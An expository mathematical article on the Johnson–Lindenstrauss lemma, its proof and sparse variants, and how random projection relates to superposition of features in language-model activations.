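# The Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma and Random Projection as a Model of How Neural Networks Store Many Features

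## Features as directions, and the question of how many fit

In 1984, William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that a set of points with very many coordinates can be mapped into far fewer dimensions with every distance between two points almost unchanged. Multiplying by a matrix of random numbers is enough to do this. Computer scientists mostly use this result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, to compress data. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, cite it because it seems to show why a language model can keep track of a great many properties of a text, apparently many more than it has numbers to record them with. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the lemma suggestive on this point but find that earlier theory set no clear bound on how many properties a network can hold.

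### Vectors, inner products and matrices

A vector is a list of numbers. We can picture a vector of three numbers as an arrow in space. For example, u = (1, 2, 2) runs one step along the first axis and two along each of the others. By the Pythagorean theorem, its length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The vector v = (2, 1, −2) also has length 3. The distance between the two arrowheads is the length of the difference u − v = (−1, 1, 4), which is √18, or about 4.24.

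The inner product of two vectors, written ⟨u, v⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Here it is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. A zero inner product means that the arrows are at a right angle, or orthogonal. In general, the inner product equals the two lengths multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For two arrows of length 1, it is just the cosine, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). This number is called the overlap of the two directions.

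The squared distance between vectors u and v is the squared length of u plus the squared length of v, minus twice their inner product, 2⟨u, v⟩. In the example, 18 = 9 + 9 − 0. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the overlap, so a theorem about the distances between them is also a theorem about their overlaps. These formulas also hold for lists of a thousand numbers, which can't be pictured as arrows in a room.

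A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) turns (3, 4, 5) into (13, 9). Each number in the output is the inner product of one row with the input. The output is also the sum of the columns, each multiplied by the matching number in the input, which here is 3 times (1, 0), plus 4 times (0, 1), plus 5 times (2, 1). This matrix reduces three dimensions to two, so different inputs can produce the same output. Both (0, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0) become (2, 1), and the output alone isn't enough to tell which one was the input.

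### What a language model's activations are

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector for each token. The entries of that vector are the model's activations, and the number of entries, d, is the model's width. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives a width of 768 for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

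Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, which is why researchers call the running total the residual stream, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Each layer contains a block called an MLP, made up of many simple units called neurons, and its output is also a sum of what each neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron's contribution as its activation times one fixed vector, so doubling the activation doubles the length of what the neuron adds without changing its direction.

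A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". Since the architecture works by adding vectors, a natural hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction, also called its representation vector, and that an active feature adds this vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. The idea is older than current language models. In 2013, researchers noticed that in word embeddings, which assign a vector to every word, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same vector separates the male and female words in both pairs.

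In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made this a general claim about neural networks, now known as the linear representation hypothesis. Part of their argument is that such a representation is convenient. A network consists mostly of linear functions (matrices), and a neuron in the next layer begins by taking an inner product with the activations, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in that single step. The features themselves can be complex. Working out that a text is sarcastic may take many layers, and only the last step, from the feature's value to the activations, has to be linear.

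The evidence that features are directions is good for some features and bad for others. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe one example in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to read the state of an Othello board from the activations of a network trained on game records. They used linear probes, which are vectors whose inner product with the activations gives the value of one feature. Probes for "black" and "white" were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for "mine" and "yours", meaning the pieces of the player to move and of the opponent, reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The network represented the board linearly, but in terms of the player to move rather than the colours people would think of first.

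Other features have not yet been successfully redescribed in this way. Days of the week lie on a circle in the two models where researchers looked, and a recurrent network stored token positions in concentric shells. Word arithmetic is also less reliable than its fame suggests. One set of embeddings solved 75% of an early collection of analogies but under 30% of a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for a named feature, in a named model, at a named layer and on named data. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That seems right, and it limits what the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma could explain, since a theorem about directions does not apply to features that are not represented as directions.

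### One matrix column for each feature

If a network has n features, each with a direction, their current values form a vector z with n entries. Most entries are zero, because any one text expresses only a small share of what a text could express. The number of features active at once is k. The simplest case is a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere and represents one feature alone at full strength. Any two different one-hot vectors are orthogonal and lie at distance √2.

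The network has only d numbers to represent n feature values, so it must map n dimensions to d. If features add up along directions, this map is a matrix A with d rows and n columns. Multiplying A by the one-hot vector of feature i gives its column i, aᵢ, so the columns of A are the feature directions. For a general vector of feature values z, the activations are f(z) = Az, the sum of the columns, each weighted by the value of its feature. Garg and colleagues use this equation as their formal statement of linear representation.

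If n is at most d, every feature can have a direction orthogonal to all the others. This is impossible for larger n, because at most d nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions. In three dimensions, for example, no fourth line can be perpendicular to all three edges that meet at the corner of a box. A network with more features than dimensions must either drop some features, by giving them columns of zeros, or let some columns overlap. Superposition is the second option, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all orthogonal.

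Overlap causes errors when a person or the next layer reads a feature. The probe bᵢ for feature i gives the reading Σⱼ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, where zⱼ is the value of feature j. The j = i term is the signal, and the other terms are interference, the error that other active features add.

The formula contains inner products between probes and directions, but not between two directions. So directions can overlap without causing interference, as long as there are enough dimensions. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature in two dimensions. For example, if "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), their inner product is 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) gives the reverse. Both features can be recovered without error because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's direction.

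This remedy fails when n is greater than d. At least one feature's direction is then a weighted sum of the others, so a probe orthogonal to all the others is also orthogonal to that direction and cannot detect the feature. Some interference is therefore unavoidable in a linear readout, which uses one fixed probe per feature and no further processing.

### Neurons and superposition

Researchers disagree about whether real language models use superposition, and much of the dispute concerns neurons. Many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated, and superposition is only one possible explanation. For example, if two features in a layer of two neurons have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. This isn't superposition, because the directions are orthogonal and there are no more features than dimensions. The essay *superposition is not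 just neuron polysemanticity* lists features like these, which are orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons, as one of three ways a neuron can respond to many things without superposition.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the best-known examples of mixed neurons were misread. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when their positive and negative activations are considered separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

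These results count against the view that networks arbitrarily combine unrelated concepts in their neurons, but they do much less to solve the problem of limited space in the residual stream. An MLP block typically has many more neurons than the stream has dimensions, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream. Even if each neuron represented exactly one concept, there would be more vectors than dimensions, so they could not all be orthogonal.

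We also have no reason to expect directions in the stream to line up with its coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that, for word embeddings, one could apply an invertible matrix to all the vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and have the same model with different coordinates. If the matrix is a rotation, it preserves every length and overlap, so the geometry of stored features depends on the angles between directions, whatever one decides about neurons.

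### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has n = 3 and d = 2. Place three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, 0.87), a₃ = (−½, −0.87).

Every pair of directions has an overlap of −½, the cosine of 120 degrees. Elhage and colleagues regard this triangle as the best arrangement for three features that are equally important and equally rare. If each feature's probe is its own direction, the readings are as follows.

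| Active features | Activations | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 1, with 2 at half strength | (¾, 0.43) | ¾ | 0 | −¾ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, its own probe correctly reads 1, but the other two read −1/2 instead of 0. If features never take negative values, replacing every negative reading with 0 removes these errors and leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. Many networks include this operation, which is called ReLU.

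When two features are active at equal strength, the ReLU still sets the third probe's reading to 0, but the two active features reduce each other's readings to half their true values. Unequal strengths are worse, because the weaker feature can be lost entirely. If feature 1 is active at full strength and feature 2 at half strength, feature 2's reading is 0, the same as if it were absent.

Better probes would not remove this interference. The three directions add up to zero, so their inner products with any probe do too. A probe that gives 1 for its own feature must therefore give a total of −1 for the other two, and the triangle already splits that total evenly, with −1/2 for each.

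A nonlinear readout can recover the features exactly if at most two are active and none is negative. It subtracts the lowest of the three readings from all of them, then multiplies by two thirds. In the second row, ½, ½ and −1 become 1, 1 and 0. In the third row, ¾, 0 and −¾ become 1, ½ and 0. The readout is nonlinear because which reading it subtracts depends on the readings themselves. In these rows the activations contained the information, but fixed probes could not recover it. In the last row the information is lost. Three features at full strength give the same activations as no features at all, so no method can tell the two apart.

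The triangle is easier than most cases in one respect, because all its interference is negative. In d dimensions, at most d + 1 directions can all overlap negatively with one another. A network that stores many times more features than it has dimensions will therefore have some pairs of directions that are orthogonal or overlap positively. Positive interference makes an absent feature look faintly present, and a plain ReLU doesn't remove it.

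How far the example carries over to a width in the hundreds or thousands depends first on how many directions fit into d dimensions if no overlap may exceed a given size. In the plane, a third direction already forces an overlap of at least a half. In high dimensions, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that many more than d directions can fit with only small overlaps.

The second question is whether training produces directions that resemble random ones. In the standard proofs of the lemma, the matrix is drawn at random, independently of the data, whereas training adjusts a network's matrix to reduce its errors on particular texts. The network's features may therefore cluster or spread apart in ways that random directions would not.

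Small overlaps keep the interference from any single feature small, but when k features are active at once, their contributions can add up. As the triangle shows, what one can read back depends on k and the reading method as well as on the angles.

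## The lemma and its proof with a random matrix, 1984–2003

The lemma began as one step in the proof of a theorem about extending functions. A function is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor, and the smallest factor that works is its Lipschitz constant. Recent theory puts the same condition on methods for reading features from activations. In *Extensions of Lipschitz Mappings into a Hilbert Space*, Johnson and Lindenstrauss (1984) took a vector-valued function defined at only n points of a larger space and asked how much its Lipschitz constant has to grow when it is extended to the whole space.

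Kirszbraun's theorem shows that the constant doesn't have to grow if distances in the larger space follow the Pythagorean theorem. In other spaces it may grow, but Marcus and Pisier had conjectured that the growth is never more than a fixed multiple of √(ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved this.

Their proof depends on reducing the number of dimensions. A Lipschitz function whose values are single numbers extends to the whole space with the same constant. If the values are vectors with d coordinates, we can extend each coordinate separately. But if all d coordinates change by 1, the vector changes by √d, so the constant may grow by a factor of √d. Any n points lie in a flat space of n − 1 dimensions, just as any three points lie in a plane, so this method alone gives a factor of about √n. Johnson and Lindenstrauss first mapped the n known values into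 a space whose dimension is proportional to ln n, changing the distances between them only a little. They extended the function there and used Kirszbraun's theorem to return to the original values. This reduced the factor to a constant times √(ln n). A later three-page paper, *A Simple proof of Johnson-Lindenstrauss extension theorem*, proves the theorem without reducing the dimension, so the theorem doesn't need the lemma.

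### The statement

Take any n points x₁, …, xₙ with any number of coordinates, D, and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1. Then there is a map f into d dimensions, where d is proportional to ln n / ε², such that every pair of points satisfies

(1 − ε)‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖².

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v. The tolerance applies to squared distances, so ε = 0.1 allows an error of about 5% in the distances themselves. Johnson and Lindenstrauss stated the lemma with an unspecified constant that depends on ε. Mathematicians took much longer to determine whether fewer dimensions would be enough.

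The original map was a projection onto a random d-dimensional subspace, followed by multiplication by √(D/d) to make up for the lost length. Matoušek, in *On variants of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, traces how others simplified it. Indyk and Motwani noticed that the rows of the matrix don't have to be orthogonal, so one can fill it with independent random numbers. Others later found matrices that take less computation to apply. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, kept the random subspace but replaced the geometry of high-dimensional spheres with a short calculation that gives an explicit number of dimensions. The same calculation works for a matrix of independent entries. This version is the easiest to follow, and Mahoney, Newhouse and Mukherjee (2009) go through it line by line in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*.

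### The proof

The proof uses a matrix A with d rows and D columns, whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and defines f(x) = Ax. (Gaussian numbers follow the bell curve, and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so f(x) − f(y) = A(x − y), and the distance between two projected points is the length of the vector A(x − y). Scaling a vector scales its image by the same factor, so we can rescale x − y to a vector u of length 1. We then have to show that ‖Au‖² is close to 1.

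The first coordinate of Au is the inner product of u with the first row of A. This is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, which is again Gaussian, and its variance is (u₁² + u₂² + … + u_D²)/d. Since u has length 1, the variance is just 1/d. The same goes for the other coordinates, which are independent of the first because they come from different rows. Each coordinate is therefore a standard Gaussian number g, with mean 0 and variance 1, divided by √d, and

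‖Au‖² = (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²) / d.

The squared length of the projected vector is an average of d squared Gaussians, each with an expected value of 1, so the squared length is correct on average.

The original dimension D no longer matters, because it entered only through the sum u₁² + … + u_D², which equals 1 whether u has a thousand coordinates or a billion. Gupta's lecture notes, *Dimension Reduction and the JL Lemma*, begin with the simplest case, where u is a one-hot vector. Au is then a single column of A, which consists of d random numbers regardless of how many columns A has.

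A squared standard Gaussian has variance 2, so the average of d independent squared Gaussians has a standard deviation of √(2/d). Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many dimensions, which is where the ε² in the lemma comes from. One bad pair among billions would break the guarantee, so we also need to know how quickly large errors become rare.

Let S = g₁² + … + g_d², and let t be any number between 0 and ½. S is at least (1 + ε)d exactly when e^(tS) is at least e^(t(1+ε)d). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity reaches a value c is at most its mean divided by c. The mean of e^(tg²) is 1/√(1 − 2t), and for independent quantities the mean of a product is the product of the means. So

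P(S ≥ (1 + ε)d) ≤ (1 − 2t)^(−d/2) · e^(−t(1+ε)d).

This holds for every t in the range, so we can pick the one that gives the smallest bound, t = ε/(2(1 + ε)). The right-hand side becomes [(1 + ε)e^(−ε)]^(d/2). Because ln(1 + ε) is at most ε − ε²/2 + ε³/3, we get

P(S ≥ (1 + ε)d) ≤ exp(−(d/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)),

where exp(x) means e^x. A matching argument for vectors that come out too short gives exp(−dε²/4), which is smaller still. The probability that the squared length of one vector is wrong by more than a fraction ε is therefore at most twice the bound for vectors that come out too long.

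The last step goes from one vector to all pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points, and the probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This rule, the union bound, doesn't require the failures to be independent, which is fortunate, since all the pairs share one matrix. The sum is at most n(n − 1) · exp(−(d/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)). Now suppose that

d ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

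The exponential is then at most e^(−2 ln n) = 1/n², and the sum is at most (n − 1)/n = 1 − 1/n. A random matrix therefore preserves all the distances with probability at least 1/n. This is more than zero, so a suitable matrix exists, which proves the lemma. The required d grows only as the logarithm of n because the number of pairs grows as the square of n, while the probability of failing to preserve a given pair's distance shrinks exponentially as d grows.

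This is Dasgupta and Gupta's condition. The success probability of 1/n is only a lower bound, derived from rather loose inequalities. One can also measure the distances after each draw and draw again if any is wrong. Dasgupta and Gupta point out that a number of draws proportional to n is enough to make success as likely as one wants.

### A million points

For n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, ln n is 13.816 and ε²/2 − ε³/3 is 0.004667. The condition gives 4 × 13.816 / 0.004667, or 11,842 dimensions after rounding up. Any million points, with any number of coordinates, can be mapped into that many dimensions with each of the roughly 500 billion squared distances correct to within 10%. The typical error is much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 1.3%, and most of the dimensions are needed to keep the rare large errors within 10%.

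The number of dimensions required grows slowly with the number of points, n, rising by about 1,974 for each tenfold increase. With n fixed at a million, adding the same number of dimensions would raise the guaranteed chance of success from one in a million to 99%.

The required number of dimensions rises steeply as ε shrinks. The software library scikit-learn computes it with the function *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, which rounds down and so gives 11,841 in this example. For a million points, it gives 663 dimensions at ε = 0.5 but 1,112,658 at ε = 0.01. The last figure is no help, because a million points always fit into 999,999 dimensions with no error. The constant has improved only slightly. Dasgupta and Gupta quote an earlier condition by Frankl and Maehara, which would require about 13,300 dimensions at ε = 0.1.

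At GPT-2's width of 768, the condition holds for a million points only if ε is about 0.45 or more. At ε = 0.1 it covers only two points, which is a trivial case because any two points lie on a line. GPT-2 may still be able to hold more features, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But "exponentially many" is not very informative about a particular network until one puts in the constants.

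### From distances to inner products

Interference between stored features depends on their inner products, so the lemma is relevant only if it covers inner products as well as distances. It does, but its guarantee for inner products is weaker.

If we add the zero vector to the list of points, the projection preserves lengths too, because a point's distance from zero is its length. Inner products satisfy 2⟨x, y⟩ = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − ‖x − y‖², and every term on the right changes little, so the inner product also changes little. Larsen and Nelson (2017) use this argument in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* to show that the inner products of the unit vectors in their construction change by at most 4ε.

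A slightly different identity gives a better constant. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, starts from

4⟨x, y⟩ = ‖x + y‖² − ‖x − y‖².

The length of x + y is the distance from x to −y, so we add the negative of every vector to the list. If x and y have length 1, the error in 4⟨Ax, Ay⟩ is at most ε(‖x + y‖² + ‖x − y‖²). The two squared lengths in the bracket always add up to 2‖x‖² + 2‖y‖², which is 4. Dividing by 4 gives

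|⟨Ax, Ay⟩ − ⟨x, y⟩| ≤ ε.

For vectors of other lengths, applying this to the rescaled vectors gives an error of at most ε‖x‖‖y‖. *Dimensionality Reduction of Affine Variational Inequalities Using Random Projections* (2014) shows that a single pair chosen in advance meets this bound with probability at least 1 − 4 exp(−(d/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)). The factor of 4 arises because each of two vectors, x + y and x − y, can be too long or too short after projection.

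Two different one-hot vectors have an inner product of 0, so the matrix A maps them to two of its columns whose inner product is between −ε and ε. Doubling the list from one million vectors to two million raises the required number of dimensions at ε = 0.1 from 11,842 to 12,436. The columns aren't exactly of length 1, but their squared lengths are at least 0.9, so the cosine of the angle between any two is at most about 0.11 in absolute value. A million feature directions can therefore be close to orthogonal in about 12,400 dimensions, where only about that many could be exactly orthogonal.

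The accuracy is weaker because the error in an inner product is additive. The allowed error in a distance is a fraction of that distance, but the allowed error in an inner product is a fraction of the product of the two vectors' lengths, however small the inner product is. For unit vectors and ε = 0.1, an inner product of 0.5 stays between 0.4 and 0.6, but one of 0.01 may be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.11 after projection, so even its sign is uncertain.

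No proof could bound the error by a fraction of the inner product. Under such a bound, an inner product of 0 would have to stay exactly 0, so the images of n one-hot vectors would all be orthogonal, which is impossible when n is greater than d.

Nor is the additive error only a worst case. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Is margin preserved after random projection?*, show that a Gaussian projection gives the correct inner product on average. The spread around that average is what causes trouble. Tadić, Becker and Neville (2024), in *Node Similarities under Random Projections*, find that for large d the projected inner product has a variance of

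(‖x‖²‖y‖² + ⟨x, y⟩²) / d.

The first term doesn't depend on the inner product. After projection to d dimensions, the inner product of two orthogonal unit vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.009 for d = 11,842.

Tadić and colleagues considered networks of linked items, where the inner product of two vectors reflects how many neighbours two items share. In one of their examples, an item with ten million neighbours and an item with ten share one neighbour. With ε = 0.01, the allowed error is 100 times the true inner product. The overlap of the two vectors is 0.0001, and reducing the standard deviation to that size would take about 100 million dimensions.

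Classification has the same weakness. Suppose a direction w separates two classes of points, so that every point in the positive class has a cosine of at least γ with w and every point in the negative class has a cosine of at most −γ. Shi and colleagues proved that, with enough dimensions, a random projection is very likely to keep the classes separate with a margin of at least γ − 2ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1 the guaranteed margin is γ − 0.22, so the result does not guarantee separation for classes with γ below 0.22.

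Although a bound on the error in distances gives a bound on the error in inner products, Larsen and Nelson note that preserving inner products up to a small additive error may not preserve short distances. For example, if two unit vectors have a squared distance of 0.01, an error of 0.1 in their inner product is ten times that squared distance.

### One vector, a fixed list and all vectors

The proof contains two results that are easy to confuse. The union bound gives the lemma itself, which is about a fixed list of n points. The step before it is about a single vector, and mathematicians call it the distributional Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. In Freksen's formulation, for any ε and any failure probability δ, there is a way of drawing a random matrix with d proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε² such that, for every vector x,

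(1 − ε)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x‖² with probability at least 1 − δ.

This result doesn't depend on the number of points. By the tail bound above, 2,271 dimensions are enough to preserve the squared length of any one vector to within 10% with 99% probability. To preserve the distances between all pairs of points in a list, one makes δ, the failure probability for each vector, smaller than 1 divided by the number of pairs, so that the failure probabilities add up to less than 1. Larsen and Nelson observe that all known proofs of the lemma work this way.

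In the distributional version, the vector must be fixed before we draw the matrix. We don't need to know the vector, so we can draw the matrix before seeing any data, as Gupta's notes point out. But we can't expect one matrix to work for every possible vector.

No matrix A with fewer rows than columns can preserve the length of every vector, even approximately. At least one of its columns is a weighted sum of the others, and the weights give a nonzero vector z for which Az = 0. The length of z drops to zero, which breaks the guarantee at any tolerance. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) maps (2, 1, −1) to (0, 0), and the matrix of the triangle's three directions maps (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0).

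Such vectors fill a subspace of at least 988,158 dimensions, because the matrix has a million columns and only 11,842 rows. But a vector chosen without regard to the matrix almost never lies in this subspace. Typically, about 1.2% (d/D) of its squared length falls outside, in the directions that the matrix keeps. This share is nearly the same from one vector to the next, so a single scaling factor approximately restores the original length.

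Any d columns of a Gaussian matrix are linearly independent with probability 1, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A nonzero vector that the matrix maps to zero must therefore have more than d nonzero entries. This means that d or fewer active features cannot cancel out completely, though they could come close.

Narayanan and Nelson (2018), in *Optimal terminal dimensionality reduction in Euclidean space*, point out that a new query may fail even after we check that a projection preserves all the distances within a database. The check covers only the listed points. A linear map to fewer dimensions can't rule out such failures, because it sends some nonzero vector z to zero, so a listed point x and the point x + z land on the same spot. Narayanan and Nelson constructed a nonlinear map that preserves the distance from every listed point to every other point in space, still with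 a number of dimensions proportional to ln n / ε².

Length estimates are least reliable when the vectors depend on the matrix. Someone who knows A can choose a nonzero vector that it maps to zero. Hardt and Woodruff showed that an attacker can force errors without knowing A, a result covered in *Sketching as a Tool for Numerical Linear Algebra* (2014). The attacker submits vectors, sees only their estimated lengths, and uses earlier answers to choose each new vector. A number of queries polynomial in d is enough, whatever the matrix. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) reduced the number to about d², up to a logarithmic factor, for any matrix with more than 40 times as many columns as rows. If the vectors don't depend on the answers, the same kind of random matrix can handle a number of them that is exponential in d.

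## Sparse and fast random projections, 2001–2026

Gaussian random matrices require a lot of computation and storage. For a million points and ε = 0.1, the matrix has 11,842 rows, so each nonzero coordinate of an input requires 11,842 multiplications. If the inputs have D = 1,000,000 coordinates, the matrix also has almost 12 billion random entries to generate and store. Since 2001, computer scientists have found matrices that need less computation and have a similar guarantee. Some consist mostly of zeros, and others have a structure that allows fast multiplication.

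If the columns of such a matrix are a network's feature directions and the rows are its neurons, then the number of nonzero entries in a column, s, is the number of neurons that help represent that feature. A trained network's weights are not independent random numbers, so it also helps to know how much of the guarantee depends on independence.

### Signs and zeros

In 2001, Dimitris Achlioptas showed that the projection matrix's entries can be much simpler than Gaussian numbers. Each entry can be a random +1 or −1, an option that Arriaga and Vempala had published two years earlier, according to Freksen. Alternatively, each entry can be +√3 with probability 1/6, −√3 with probability 1/6, and 0 with probability 2/3, which skips two thirds of the multiplications. After division by √d, both matrices meet the same condition as the Gaussian one, so 11,842 rows are still enough.

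Garivier and Pilliat (2024), in *On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, give a short proof. For vectors that the projection makes too long, the Gaussian proof uses only one fact about a standard Gaussian number g, which is that e^(tg²) has mean 1/√(1 − 2t). The same bound holds for other random numbers X if the mean of e^(λX) is at most e^(λ²/2) for every λ, with equality when X is a standard Gaussian. Achlioptas's entries have this property, and so does a weighted sum of independent entries that have it, if the squared weights add up to 1. Let X be such a sum, and let g be independent of X. Averaging e^(√(2t)·Xg) over g first gives the mean of e^(tX²), while averaging over X first gives at most the mean of e^(tg²). The order doesn't affect the result, so the mean of e^(tX²) is also at most 1/√(1 − 2t), and the rest of the Gaussian proof applies unchanged.

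Vectors that come out too short need a different argument, because frequent zero entries could make the output too small. Garivier and Pilliat use the fact that X² has mean 1 and X⁴ has mean at most 3. This also limits how often an entry can be zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the mean of X² is at most the probability that X is nonzero times the mean of X⁴, so X must be nonzero with probability at least 1/3. Achlioptas's distribution is the only one that reaches this limit.

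Using many more zeros can distort the length of a one-hot vector, which the projection maps to a single column of the matrix. Suppose that each entry is nonzero independently, so that a column has s nonzero entries on average, each of size 1/√s. The number of nonzero entries varies by about √s from column to column, so the squared length of a column varies by about 1/√s. Keeping that variation down to ε requires s to be about 1/ε², or more if large errors have to be rare. But d is proportional to ln n / ε², so this leaves little room for zeros.

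### A fixed number of nonzeros in each column

The variation disappears if every column has exactly the same number of nonzeros. Dasgupta, Kumar and Sarlós (2010), in *A Sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform*, came close to this and were the first to get the number below 1/ε². They make s copies of each input coordinate, divide each copy by √s, and add it with a random sign to a randomly chosen output coordinate. The entries of the resulting matrix are no longer independent, because a copy that lands in one row cannot also land in another. This dependence reduces the error but makes the proof harder.

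Their s is proportional to ε⁻¹ log(1/δ) log²(d/δ), where δ is the probability of failing on any one vector. This is a large saving over 1/ε² when ε is very small, but the theorem gives nothing useful at ordinary tolerances. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², small enough to cover all pairs of a million points, the theorem's constants give about 33,000 rows and 6.4 million copies of each coordinate.

Part of the problem is that two copies of the same coordinate can land in the same row, where they reinforce or cancel each other and change the length of the column. *Sparser Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Kane and Nelson, 2010) prevents this by always using s different rows. One can choose them at random without repeats, or divide all d rows into s equal blocks and choose one row from each. Kane and Nelson proved that s proportional to ε⁻¹ log(1/δ) is then enough, with d still proportional to ε⁻²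 log(1/δ). The fraction of nonzero entries is therefore roughly ε.

Every column now has length 1, since it contains s entries of size 1/√s. For an input x of length 1, the squared length of the output differs from 1 only because of collisions, where two columns i and j both have a nonzero entry in the same row. Each collision adds ±2xᵢxⱼ/s. The signs are random, so the total error is zero on average, and the proof must bound the probability that it is large.

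A random projection needs much less randomness than a dense matrix contains. One of Kane and Nelson's constructions uses a number of random bits proportional to log(1/δ) log D. For a million coordinates and δ = 10⁻¹², that is 40 × 20 = 800 bits times some constant, compared with 12 billion for a full matrix of signs. They also show that the nonzeros can have fixed positions and random signs, as long as no two columns share more than a constant times s²/d rows, which is about what two random columns would share. An error-correcting code, a list of strings of symbols that differ from one another in most places, can supply such positions, but it requires a slightly larger s.

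If we only want the columns to be nearly orthogonal, we can do without random signs too. Nelson and Nguyễn (2012), in *Sparsity Lower Bounds for Dimensionality Reducing Maps*, describe how to turn a code into such a matrix, an observation they credit to Noga Alon. For example, working modulo 31, we can give each feature its own polynomial a + bt + ct² + et³ with coefficients from 0 to 30, which allows 31⁴ = 923,521 features. We divide 961 rows into 31 blocks of 31, one block for each value of t. In each block, a feature's column has a single nonzero entry, 1/√31, in the row that matches its polynomial's value at t. Two different polynomials of degree 3 or less agree for at most three values of t, so two columns share at most three nonzero rows, and their inner product is at most 3/31, or about 0.097.

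The union bound for a Gaussian matrix required about 12,400 dimensions to guarantee overlaps of roughly this size between a million directions. The polynomials need only 961, with 31 nonzeros per column and no random numbers. But their guarantee covers only the distances between one-hot vectors, whereas a random matrix very probably works for any list of points fixed in advance.

### Why one-hot vectors are the hard case

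If two columns each have s nonzero entries of size 1/√s, a row where both have a nonzero entry of the same sign adds (1/√s)² = 1/s to their overlap, which is 0.2 when s = 5. Nelson and Nguyễn proved that, for a large number of columns, no choice of signs can make the shared rows always cancel.

Suppose that there are more than ten times as many columns as rows, all nonzero entries have size 1/√s, and no overlap exceeds ε. The n columns contain ns nonzeros. At least half of them have the same sign, say positive, so some row contains at least ns/(2d) positive entries, which is more than 5s. Let N be the number of columns with a positive entry in this row, and delete the row from all of them. Each overlap among these columns falls by 1/s, to at most ε − 1/s. If s were less than 1/(2ε), all of these overlaps would be below −1/(2s).

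But many vectors can't all point away from one another. The squared length of their sum would be at most N − N(N − 1)/(2s). Since a squared length is never negative, N could be at most 2s + 1, which contradicts N being more than 5s. So s must be at least 1/(2ε), which is 5 for ε = 0.1.

Nelson and Nguyễn get a stronger bound by applying the argument to groups of 2εs rows instead of a single row. When d is proportional to ln n / ε², some column must have at least about ε⁻¹ log n / log(1/ε) nonzeros. Kane and Nelson's construction is therefore within a factor of log(1/ε) of the best possible. The bound still holds when the entries differ in size, and adding rows reduces the required number of nonzeros only slowly. At constant ε, d has to grow as a power of n, instead of as its logarithm, to keep s fixed as n grows.

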